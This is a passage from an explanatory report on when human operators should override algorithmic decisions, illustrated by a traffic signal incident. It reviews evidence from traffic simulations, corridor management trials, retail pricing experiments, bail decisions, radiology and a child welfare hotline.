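Let X be the data available to the algorithm, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's judgement. If the expert has no private information, Ŷ does not help predict Y once X is known. The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same X. It then swaps the two expert judgements in each pair with probability 1/2, counts the errors, and repeats this random swapping many times. If the expert knew nothing beyond X, the swapped judgements would do about as well as the real ones. If the real judgements beat almost all the swapped versions, the expert was using information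 that is not in X.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors can judge who needs hospital care using a standard risk score based on nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of the patients, and 55 per cent of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 per cent and caught almost as many of the serious cases. Some of the doctors' excess admissions were presumably deliberate, since sending home someone who then bleeds badly is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, and that difference in harm justifies a low threshold for admission.

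The team then compared 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. In most pairs, a swap would have made no difference because the doctors had treated both patients alike or the outcomes were the same. A swap would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only 2. If the doctors had no private information, those 44 pairs should have split roughly evenly, so the doctors evidently knew something that the score did not include. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not among the nine characteristics.

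A traffic agency could run the same test on its alarms. Before checking a camera, the operator would record whether the street was probably closed. Someone would later establish whether it was, even for alarms the operator dismissed, because otherwise the data would leave out the closures the operator missed. An analyst would then pair alarms with the same flow, occupancy and time of day. Suppose 40 pairs each had one closed street and one open street, and the operator had judged the two differently. If the operator was right in 33 pairs and wrong in 7, the chance of doing that well by luck would be about 1 in 50,000. If the pairs split 20 to 20, the operator's hunches would add nothing to the detector data.

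A single district might need most of a year to collect enough pairs, since the detection program RAID caught about 67 logged incidents in a 167-day trial.

Such a test has to use the closure itself as the outcome, not the resulting queue, because the operator's judgement does not affect whether a main has burst. Alur and colleagues caution that their method does not cover judgements that affect the outcome. An operator who expects a long queue will try to prevent it, and if the operator succeeds, the forecast will look wrong.

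The test also doesn't show how to use the information, since the doctors passed it while making more errors than a simple rule. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose sorting cases into groups within which no available algorithm can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. They then check whether the expert's judgement is correlated with the outcome in each group, and give it weight only where it is. They prove that this reduces the average squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

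For example, suppose the street is closed in 20 per cent of a group of alarms. The best constant guess has a squared error of 0.16. Suppose also that the operator calls the street closed in 20 per cent of the alarms, and that in 15 per cent of all the alarms the street is both called closed and really closed. The covariance is 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.11, so giving weight to the operator's judgement cuts the error by at least 0.048, or almost a third.

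Alur and colleagues tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, which three radiologists and eight algorithms checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The algorithms date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current AI. On average, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in the 29.6 per cent of cases where every algorithm reported a collapse, the radiologists did better than any of them. They correctly cleared between 19 and 48 per cent of the patients without a collapse in that group, but missed between 7 and 27 per cent of the real collapses. Whether that is an improvement depends again on how much harm each kind of error does.

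The control-room equivalent would be to send operators the kinds of alarm on which their judgement has proved informative and leave the rest to the software. This uses operators' limited attention better than asking them to review every alarm.

An operator who can predict a closure may still respond to it badly. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) extend the test from predictions to actions, using records from university advisers who help students at risk of dropping out. They show that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for what they call expertly targeted action, and that records alone can't prove that actions were expertly targeted. An operator's overrides might coincide with short delays because the operator chose the right junctions, or because that operator tends to step in when queues are about to clear anyway. A log of overrides and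 delays would look the same in both cases. To tell which explanation is right, an agency would need an experiment or a trustworthy simulation of the same incidents without the override.

### When the dispute is about the aim

The burst main is a factual problem, because everyone wants traffic to keep moving but the controller has a wrong figure for one street. In other overrides, the controller's figures are all correct but the operator rejects its aim. An operator can tell the two apart by asking whether the controller would still act differently if it had all the operator's information. A max-pressure controller with the eastbound saturation flow set to zero would give the green to northbound traffic, much as the operator would. A controller that minimises vehicle delay would keep pedestrians waiting even with a perfect count of them.

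The second kind of override doesn't depend on p, because nobody doubts the facts. People can disagree about how much one person's waiting should count against another's. If a pedestrian's minute counts the same as a vehicle's, Mushkani's pedestrian-friendly fallback plan reduced total delay as long as there were no more than about eight vehicles per pedestrian. If a pedestrian's minute counts for w vehicle-minutes, the limit becomes about 8w. With 16 vehicles per pedestrian, the plan reduces total weighted delay only if a pedestrian's minute counts for at least two vehicle-minutes. A council might well decide that it does, since a driver stays dry and a bus counts as one vehicle however many people are on it. But no detector can measure w, and a duty operator has no special knowledge of it.

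The test for private information doesn't help here either, because it requires an outcome that both sides agree on. The model by Pokharel and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook this requirement. Its default rule gives a housing place to the household in greatest need, and the worker overrides that rule when another household would benefit more. The model counts every such override as a gain in total welfare. Someone who believes the neediest should come first would count the same override as a loss, and data on outcomes would not settle the disagreement.

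An override that begins with a fact can also depend on how heavily the operator counts harms relative to benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for this weighting. An operator who thinks delay caused by a mistaken override is twice as bad as delay left alone would double C, which raises the first threshold from 0.20 to about 0.34. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that such differences in weighting help explain why doctors' real decisions depart from the simple formula.

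At the burst main, the cap also makes some pedestrians wait longer, because people cross the northbound street during the eastbound green. Suppose the walk signal runs until 8 seconds before that green ends. The average wait is then about 10 seconds with 55 seconds of green and about 38 seconds with 15. If 200 people cross during the 20-minute override, they wait about 1.6 hours longer in total, while the override saves 44 vehicle-hours. A minute of pedestrian waiting would have to count for about 28 vehicle-minutes to make the override not worthwhile. Hardly anyone would set the weight that high, so the operator can go ahead without settling what pedestrians' time is worth.

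When the case for an override depends on how much weight the controller should give to different road users, the operator should refer the question to whoever sets signal policy. An override for a burst water main is needed only until the main is repaired, but a controller that gives pedestrians too little weight will keep causing the same problem. Repeated overrides to correct the weighting are a reason to change the controller's objective.

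## What interventions have achieved on the roads

The savings calculated for the burst main assume a single junction with steady traffic. Simulations of whole networks have produced results ranging from a saving of more than 300 vehicle-hours during a short closure to a small loss. There is less evidence from real streets.

### Comparing like with like

Operators override signals on days when traffic is bad, so a raw comparison with ordinary days makes overrides look harmful. Suppose delay in a district averages 50 vehicle-hours on a normal morning and 150 on mornings when somebody overrides the signals. If delay on those mornings would have averaged 200 vehicle-hours without any intervention, the overrides reduced it by an average of 50, even though the raw comparison makes them appear to triple it.

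Comparing traffic just before and just after an override overstates its benefit. Operators tend to step in when a queue is near its worst, and most incidents eventually clear, so delay would often have fallen anyway.

A simulation avoids both problems by replaying one incident twice with the same arriving traffic, once under the controller alone and once with the intervention. The difference in delay between the two runs is what an agency wants to know. However, simulated drivers behave as the modellers assume, and the result can depend heavily on how many are assumed to divert. Many replays also start the response at a fixed time, which leaves out the minutes a control room takes to learn of the incident.

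Matching estimates an override's effect on real drivers by comparing an incident in which operators intervened with a similar one in which they did not, at the same time of day and with the same number of lanes closed. The two incidents may still differ in whatever led operators to intervene. If they acted in one crash because a camera showed a lorry across the junction, the difference in delay reflects the lorry as well as the override.

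In a randomised trial, chance decides which incidents get the intervention, so the operators' reasons no longer matter. The difficulty is finding enough incidents. For a trial with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate formula is

incidents in each group = 16 × (standard deviation of delay / reduction to be detected)²

Delay varies a great deal between incidents. If its standard deviation is as large as the average delay, detecting a halving of delay takes 64 incidents in each group, or 128 in total. A corridor with 35 suitable incidents a year would need almost four years. Detecting a 10 per cent reduction would take 3,200 incidents in total, or about 91 years. Pairing similar incidents before randomising would reduce the variation, and halving the standard deviation cuts the number of incidents needed to a quarter.

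None of the studies below randomised real incidents. Most replayed them in simulation.

### Auckland: SCATS with and without help

Koorey and colleagues connected real SCATS software to a simulation of Auckland's North Shore. Their work is especially relevant because it compares an intervention against adaptive control rather than a fixed plan.

Their first study, from 2006 and 2007, simulated an afternoon incident that closed one motorway lane for 30 minutes and a second lane for the first 15. SCATS adapted by itself to the drivers who diverted onto nearby streets, but immediate changes aimed at the diversion routes worked better. Presumably, this is because SCATS has to wait for diverted drivers to reach its detector loops, whereas an operator who knows about the incident can lengthen the greens before they arrive. The benefits were limited to particular routes.

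The second study, published in 2014, used a larger network. At 4 p.m. a simulated incident closed the kerb lane of Northcote Road, a main street leading to the motorway, for 15 minutes and slowed the other lane to 30 kilometres an hour. The researchers changed cycle lengths and splits and linked neighbouring junctions to favour traffic running parallel to the motorway.

| Measure | SCATS with its usual plans | SCATS with revised plans |
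|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time | 499 s | 490 s |
| Standard deviation | 71 s | 39 s |
| Range | 430–593 s | 459–556 s |
| Total travel time | 10,871 vehicle-hours | 10,706 vehicle-hours |

Mean travel time fell by just under 2 per cent and its standard deviation by 45 per cent. Koorey and colleagues put more weight on the fall in standard deviation, since drivers value predictable journeys. But the standard deviation apparently describes the spread between the averages of whole simulation runs, not between individual journeys. There were only five runs with the usual plans and four with the revised ones, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The change in the mean is also uncertain, as the improvement was 9 seconds with a standard error of roughly 40 seconds. The results are compatible with a useful gain, no effect or some harm.

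Results also varied between routes. On one diversion route, speed rose by 14 per cent and the average journey fell from 663 to 583 seconds. On another, speed fell by 3 per cent and the average journey rose from 751 to 771 seconds. Counting only these two routes, the change reduces total delay as long as the route that slowed down carries fewer than four times as many drivers as the one that sped up.

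The study's most impressive figures come from a different scenario, a breakdown on the motorway. Message signs and opening the hard shoulder to traffic cut average trip times by 20 per cent, without any retiming of signals. The comparison is uneven, however, because without these measures congestion kept about 3,900 vehicles from entering the simulated network.

Koorey and colleagues report that the model did not meet New Zealand's calibration standards for economic evaluation and could not run two SCATS tools that might have helped, the Unusual Congestion Monitor and the routine VR83. SCATS alone may therefore perform somewhat better on real streets than it did in the model.

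The study also examined a real closure of the southbound motorway, from 17:50 to 19:33. The signal plan at the nearest interchange stayed locked for 75 minutes, overriding SCATS, but the study measured only how many drivers diverted. Flow at the previous exit, where a sign advised drivers to leave, rose by about 150 per cent. This implies that roughly 30 per cent of motorway traffic diverted, although one of the exit's two detector loops had failed. In trials of such signs in nine European cities, the average diversion was 11 per cent. A response plan that relies on diversion could therefore be much less effective on some roads than on others.

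### Michigan: keeping traffic out of a closed street

In their 1996 simulation, Taylor and Narupiti closed a street midway between two junctions on an imaginary grid, with traffic typical of Troy, Michigan. They compared three responses with leaving the signals on a fixed plan. The first, metering (or gating), held vehicles at the junction upstream. The second diverted them around the closure on two parallel streets. The third combined diversion with new green times at junctions along the way, set by a rule much like that of SCATS.

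| Response | Saved in a 5-minute closure | 10-minute closure | 15-minute closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | 1 | 35 | 251 |
| Diversion | 0 | 56 | 324 |
| Diversion with retiming | −7 | 43 | 261 |

Diversion with retiming saved 261 vehicle-hours of travel time across the network, the figure highlighted in the abstract. Diversion alone saved 324, so retiming the signals added 62 vehicle-hours of delay.

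In the 15-minute closure, retiming gave diverted drivers more green time for their left turns, which saved them about 14 vehicle-hours. The extra green time came from other traffic at the same junctions, which lost 71 vehicle-hours.

Retiming did harm in some cases but helped in others. With 15 per cent more traffic and a 10-minute closure, it saved 39 vehicle-hours beyond what diversion achieved. It also helped slightly at normal demand when the rule equalised the time vehicles spent standing still instead of the degree of saturation. Whether retiming is worthwhile can therefore depend on both the amount of traffic and the choice of rule.

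The length of the closure mattered even more. Without intervention, a 5-minute closure added 14 vehicle-hours of travel time, a 10-minute closure 108 and a 15-minute closure 419. Tripling the duration therefore multiplied the delay by 30, whereas the simple queue arithmetic used for the burst main would multiply it by nine. The increase was larger because the queue began to block the junction upstream after about three and a half minutes and then spread. The 15-minute closure caused congestion that lasted 80 minutes. All three responses prevented the blocking, which probably explains why even metering saved so much without rerouting anyone.

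At the other extreme, closing one of the two lanes had no measurable effect because drivers moved into the other lane, so an operator would have gained nothing by intervening.

The savings look larger than a city should expect because every simulated driver obeyed the instruction to divert and the signals were on a fixed plan before anyone intervened. Taylor and Narupiti describe a 1985 simulation by Hunt and Holland that shows how much the fixed plan can matter. With a road closed and traffic diverted, drivers on the diversion lost an average of 106 seconds each under fixed signals and 44 under SCOOT, an adaptive system. The network had plenty of spare capacity, which suited SCOOT, but the result suggests that adaptive control can provide much of the benefit before an operator intervenes.

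Changing signal timings after an incident does not always help. In another simulation that Taylor and Narupiti review, software recalculated green times every three minutes after an incident on a main street. It gave no consistent benefit once some drivers had route guidance. Its developers blamed the optimiser, which was still using traffic flows from before the incident. The burst main causes a similar problem, because the controller keeps using a saturation flow that is no longer correct.

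### Officers and operators at the controls

At least one experiment has tested manual signal control directly. In *Evaluation of manual traffic-signal control* (2013), people operated a simulated junction using controls like those of a real roadside signal, while more traffic arrived than the junction could serve. The researchers compared the results with those of the normal signal plan from Charlottesville, Virginia, and two plans from optimisation software.

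Both hand control and the optimised plans improved on the normal plan. Hand control reduced delay the most, but its advantage over the optimised plans was statistically significant only in the operators' third and fourth attempts, not across all attempts.

Practice is a plausible explanation, since a person, unlike a fixed plan, can respond to each queue as it forms. But the operators may partly have learned the particular traffic in the simulation, and singling out the later attempts makes a chance finding more likely. If the effect is real, it is a reason to train operators, because a police officer who runs a signal by hand once a year gets little practice. The experiment did not compare people with adaptive control, so it provides no evidence that they can beat it.

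Ding, He and colleagues (2015) studied how police officers and others decide when to change signals by hand in *Modeling Traffic Control Agency Decision Behavior for Multimodal Manual Signal Control*. In their model, an officer feels more pressure to change the signal as queues of vehicles and pedestrians grow and as each group waits longer at red. The officer changes the phase once the pressure meets certain criteria and the minimum green time has passed. The team fitted the model to the behaviour of real officers on a simulator, then found its predictions consistent with other simulator data and with video from a real junction.

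Judging by the model, officers use much the same information as an automated controller that responds to queues and waiting times. At the burst main, a controller that responded only to these would give green to the stationary eastbound queue. An officer at the roadside would do better because they could see the hole, and probably not because they had a better general method of timing signals.

### Dallas and San Diego: recommended plans in live use

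Integrated corridor management treats a motorway, the streets beside it and public transport as one system. The US Department of Transportation supported demonstrations on US-75 in Dallas and I-15 in San Diego, which began operating around 2013. In both, software recommended response plans to the people running the corridor.

The main lanes of US-75 carry more than 330,000 vehicles a day, according to *Dallas Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Project* (Miller, Bouattoura and colleagues, 2015). The software chose plans by fixed rules. It recommended a short diversion to the road alongside if an incident affected at least one lane, traffic had slowed below 30 miles an hour, the queue was between half a mile and a mile long, and the road alongside was moving at more than 20 miles an hour. If the queue was four miles or longer and the alternative roads were also slow, it could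 recommend sending drivers to light rail. Local agencies had approved more than 400 plans in advance, and a coordinator decided whether to enact each recommendation, according to FHWA's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management*.

In 14 months of records, Miller and colleagues counted 1,527 events during operating hours. The software recommended a plan for 319 of them, about one in five. Of the 301 plans they classified, 246 only passed on information. The other 55, equal to about 4 per cent of all events, included actions that could be put into effect.

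Alexiadis and Chu (2016), in *Integrated Corridor Management Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation for the U.S.-75 Corridor*, report how often the coordinator declined. Between December 2013 and December 2014, by their count, the software issued 200 plans, of which 35 were implementable. On 40 occasions the coordinator chose not to implement a recommended plan. (Miller and colleagues' monthly figures add up to 264 plans for the same period, so the two counts evidently used different definitions.)

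The rejection rate depends on how the 40 refusals were counted. If they were among the 200 plans, the coordinator declined 20 per cent. If they were all actionable plans in addition to the 35, the coordinator declined 40 of 75, or 53 per cent. To judge whether the refusals were wise, the agency would have to record the coordinator's reasons and estimate what each rejected plan would have done.

Neither city produced a before-and-after comparison using road data. FHWA's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* explains that there were too few activations and no comparable incidents from before and after the launch. Both regions were also adding road capacity at the time, which would have made any comparison harder to interpret.

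Alexiadis and Chu therefore combined matching with simulation. They grouped days from before the launch by features such as traffic, rainfall, lanes closed and incident length. For eight of the groups that mattered most, they found a similar incident from after the launch, aiming for a traffic volume within 5 per cent and a duration within 20 per cent. They then simulated that day with and without the new system.

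The system saved an expected 143 person-hours a day, or 22,004 a year, in the busy directions (southbound in the morning and northbound in the evening). The largest saving in a single morning was 262 person-hours. Travel times did not improve in the quieter directions, and in one southbound evening scenario the system added 1,546 person-hours, an increase of 1.41 per cent.

The annual saving leaves out that loss, which could easily be larger. The southbound scenario represents a group of days that made up 28.8 per cent of evenings. If the system added 1,546 person-hours on each of them, the loss averaged over all evenings would be about 445 person-hours a day, three times the gain in the busy directions. This calculation is rough, because one simulated evening represents the whole group and the system would not have activated a plan on every such evening, but it makes the overall benefit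 uncertain.

The effects are also small compared with the model's possible errors. A loss of 1,546 person-hours is 1.41 per cent of the total of about 110,000 person-hours, so a saving of a few hundred is a fraction of one per cent. The modellers accepted differences of up to 15 per cent between simulated and observed traffic near each incident. Many such errors affect both runs equally and cancel out, but an error in how many drivers follow a sign remains because it affects only the run with the new system.

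Surveys suggest that drivers responded a little. After incidents in the evening peak, the share who made a minor change of route rose from 28 to 35 per cent. Far fewer switched to public transport, and roughly three-quarters of drivers said they had never changed their mode of travel when they learned of congestion before a trip.

A ten-hour incident on US-75 on 2 May 2014 might have been the system's best opportunity, but software faults had left it only partly working. Alexiadis and Chu's simulation indicates that a fully working system would have helped travellers that day and raised public transport use by up to 5.5 per cent.

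Less is known about time savings in San Diego. Dion and Skabardonis (2015) report in *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* that the system could identify incidents, develop response plans and carry them out, either automatically or after operators approved them. In simulations, its benefits consistently exceeded its costs, but full evaluations were not yet available. The corridor was also a favourable test site, chosen partly for the good main roads beside the motorway, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego*.

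Koorey and colleagues conclude that incident plans work best where many vehicles can benefit and at least one obvious alternative route has spare capacity. This often means just before or after the peak, because alternative routes may be full at its height.

### Long closures and lost bridges

*Operation of traffic signal systems in oversaturated conditions*, an American research report, gives a reason for operators not to keep one signal setting throughout a long incident, even a good one. The research team simulated Reston Parkway, a busy road in Virginia, over several hours in which demand exceeded capacity. They tried cycles of 100, 140 and 180 seconds with several kinds of offset, and scored each combination on delay, stops and the number of vehicles served.

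No single timing plan was best throughout. In the scenario examined most closely, with traffic metered upstream, short cycles worked best while queues were building and clearing. Long cycles worked best in between, when the priority was to get as many vehicles through as possible. The best cycle length for the recovery differed in other scenarios, so the useful lesson is that timings need to change as congestion develops. The team advised against using one plan for congestion lasting more than about an hour. The simulations covered ordinary peaks and drivers never changed route, but the same concern applies to a ten-hour closure.

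When a bridge fails without warning, it may stay closed for months. On the first morning, the closure is an incident like the burst main, only larger. Within days everybody knows about it, so the operator no longer has useful information that others lack, and the remaining work is for engineers to retime the signals.

A lost bridge, however, makes a field trial much easier. The bridge is closed every morning, so engineers could choose at random each day between the old signal plans and new ones. If delay varied between mornings by only 20 per cent of its average, the formula above implies that they would need 64 mornings with each plan to detect a 10 per cent reduction, or about six months of weekdays. The trial would have to start after drivers had settled into new routes, so it would measure the benefit of good timings but not of a control room acting in the first ten minutes.

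### Matching the intervention to the incident

The evidence for operator intervention is strongest for complete closures that last long enough to block other junctions, and much weaker for fine adjustments to adaptive signals.

| Incident | Intervention | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| One lane blocked, with room in the next | None needed | No measurable delay to save in Michigan |
| Full closure of about 5 minutes | Metering, diversion or retiming | Almost no gain, and a small loss from retiming |
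| Full closure of 10 to 15 minutes | Metering or diversion | Large savings over fixed signals, probably smaller over adaptive control |
| Lane closure on a busy main street | Revised SCATS plans | Gains on some routes and losses on others, with no clear average effect |
| Motorway incident | Coordinated corridor plan | Small simulated gains in busy directions and losses in others |
| Junction with more traffic than it can serve | Hand control | Better than a normal fixed plan, and perhaps better than an optimised one after practice |
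| Approach completely blocked | Corrected capacity figures | 14 to 24 per cent less delay in one simulation |

The 2026 simulation by Wei and colleagues, in the last row, is the closest to the burst main because it tests what happens when an adaptive controller is given the information it was missing. The Michigan and Charlottesville studies measured savings over fixed plans, so they are a poor guide to what an operator can add to adaptive control.

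In Michigan, where retiming had disappointing results, extra green for diverted drivers came at the expense of other drivers who could have used it. Capping the eastbound green at the burst main takes green from a street where no vehicle can move, so only pedestrians waiting to cross lose by it. Michigan's experience therefore does not count against the cap. It does suggest that the operator should also stop drivers from entering the eastbound street at the previous junction, because once that junction is blocked, no split at the burst main will clear it.

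## What overrides have achieved in other kinds of work

None of the road studies randomised real overrides, but researchers have done so in retail. Studies of courts, hospitals and a child welfare hotline also cover people who can overrule or ignore an algorithm's advice. In retail and the courts, overrides on average did harm or made no clear difference to the outcome that mattered most, though a minority of overrides, or of the people making them, beat the algorithm.

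### Blocking overrides at random

For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American car parts retailer. Its software flagged products that sold badly in a particular store, so that the company could free the shelf space. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company's buyers overrode the software on more than half of these products and kept them. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the researchers applied the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

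Overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall compared with following the software throughout, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for parts new to the market. The software had no sales history for these parts, but buyers could ask suppliers about early demand. Suppliers see that demand because dealerships handle repairs under warranty and order parts from the manufacturers. Overrides reduced profitability overall because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline.

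If new parts earn a tenth of the retailer's profit, overrides on them add about 2.3 per cent to total profit and overrides on everything else subtract about 8.1 per cent, a net loss of 5.8 per cent. Accepting overrides only on new parts would turn that loss into a 2.3 per cent gain, even if the buyers became no more skilful.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm there sets a discount of 0 to 70 per cent for each product in each country and, as with an adaptive signal, its decision takes effect unless somebody changes it. Managers who follow fashion trends can increase the discount but not reduce it, and they choose one discount for all countries. Their changes affected about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

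The company's software predicted the profit margin at each manager's discounted price and at the algorithm's price, and for a pilot the researchers ranked the discounts by the difference. They took the worst-ranked half, covering almost 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of those discounts for 15 days. They randomised groups of similar products instead of single ones, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another. A larger experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked discounts regardless of rank.

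The table shows how blocking affected the products whose prices managers had tried to change.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit | Standard error of the profit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, worse half only | −60.3% | +236.5% | 29.8 points |
| Larger experiment, all | −38.1% | −12.7% | 8.5 points |
| Larger experiment, worse half | −20.9% | +10.5% | 9.9 points |
| Larger experiment, better half | −51.2% | −32.1% | 11.0 points |

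The pilot's profit figure is so high partly because the base was small. Under the managers' discounts, losses in one half of the pilot sample partly offset profits in the other. The worse half of the larger experiment included the same kind of override, and the gain from blocking overrides there was too small to distinguish from zero.

The result for the better half is clearer. Blocking those overrides cut profit by about a third, so the managers had raised profit on these products by about 47 per cent. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happened to unsold stock. Blocking overrides left more of it, so a longer trial might have produced results more favourable to the managers.

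Surprisingly, the company's own software could sort good overrides from bad, even though it lacked the managers' knowledge of fashion. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, explain this. Managers could exceed these limits, and did well when the forecast also indicated that a lower price would pay. Some of their success may therefore have come from having more freedom than the algorithm, as well as from private information.

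The same filter would fail at the burst main. A controller still using a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour would predict that cutting the eastbound green to 15 seconds holds back hundreds of drivers who could otherwise leave, so the filter would rank the operator's cap among the worst overrides of the day. A forecast can help filter routine adjustments, but an operator who has confirmed a closure needs a way to bypass the filter.

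### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

Bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from 2016 to 2020. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored each defendant using factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention.

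Judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

Evaluating these decisions requires knowing whether people held in jail would have missed a court date if released, which nobody can observe. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to address this problem. Traffic engineers can simulate the outcomes they cannot observe.

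The rota assigned judges almost at random to people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released little more than 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. The people a very lenient judge releases are close to a representative sample of all defendants, including those most judges would detain.

Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of defendants see misconduct among 15.7 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it among 15.2 per cent. A straight line through these two points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent if every defendant were released. The study's own line, fitted to all 62 judges, gave the same estimate.

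The researchers then repeated the calculation using only defendants at or below a given risk score. For those whom the algorithm would release, a little over 80 per cent of the total, the estimate was 13.8 per cent. Doing this for a range of scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate, so that they could calculate

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

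Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who released more people than the algorithm recommended but ranked their risks in the same order would score zero.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, and they kept the 90 per cent figure in the 2025 journal version. They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be below half.

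The conclusion depends heavily on the rota. Without it, because of the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. The conclusion depends less on the straight line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge had gone, and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

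The estimates also imply that judges may have detained the wrong people. Misconduct was 15.9 per cent among the 83 per cent of defendants who were released, against an estimated 14.7 per cent for all defendants. On those figures, only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, so this could be chance, but it shows how a judge could do worse than choosing at random whom to detain.

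The better judges overrode about as often as the others and had similar experience, but few were former police officers. They outperformed a model that predicted their decisions from the algorithm's data, which suggests that they also used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

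A judge's performance in earlier cases predicted later performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. But the estimates were too imprecise to rate most judges individually, even though the average judge had heard about 610 cases and made about 110 overrides. An operator who overrides signals twice a week would need about a year to make that many overrides.

### More information or more advice

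An operator's screen usually shows both the software's conclusions and other evidence about the street. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) measured the value of each kind of information separately for radiologists. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past cases. They read some with no other information, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

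The AI model was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, though it dates from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the model's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing patients' clinical histories cut their average error by 4.0 per cent.

The researchers measured error as the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the majority view of five specialists. Those specialists had also read the clinical history, which may have favoured radiologists who saw it. The gain was small, but it came from information the AI lacked, while advice from a more accurate AI produced no clear gain.

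The predictions did help when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and they did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that this model described the radiologists' reasoning best:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × AI evidence + 0.87 × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who reasoned ideally would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

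Operators could make this second mistake with a congestion map. In the earlier example, an independent report from a navigation app raised the chance that a loop alarm was true from about 5 to 74 per cent. If the operator sees the street turn red on a map that uses data from the same loops, the chance is still about 5 per cent, so an operator who trusted the map as much as the app report would be far too confident.

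Because radiologists combined the evidence so poorly, it was usually best to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone. If missed diagnoses were harmful enough, radiologists would read about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

### Risk scores with wrong inputs

The closest parallel to the burst main comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that used public records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The software labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

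The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros. The software had calculated some scores from false inputs, much as the signal controller keeps using the saturation flow of an open street.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from before and after the launch and compared them with those that workers had seen. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it gave that label by mistake. They investigated about 45 per cent of all the reports in the study.

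Workers did better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. These choices seem to have been good, since more than half of the investigations into underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigations in that range.

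It is less clear whether workers recognised the errors. They may have noticed that particular scores looked wrong, or just relied on the call and the records. The correct score summarised those records, so decisions based on the records would match the correct score more closely than the faulty one, even if a worker never looked at the score on the screen.

Workers took some account of the software. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after. But within this group, the share was about the same however low the displayed score was, which suggests that other information was decisive. Nobody assigned the errors at random, so faulty scores may have been more common in some kinds of case.

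De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the call and the original records, and their experience of making these decisions before they had the software. A signal operator has a similar advantage only when they have a source of information that does not depend on the controller's inputs, such as a camera or a police officer's phone call.

Good overrides can also hide a fault. The researchers suggest that workers might have found the database error if the software had shown the data behind each score. In a control room, an operator who corrects the same approach every week may be compensating for a broken loop that an engineer should repair.

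### Reviews of many studies

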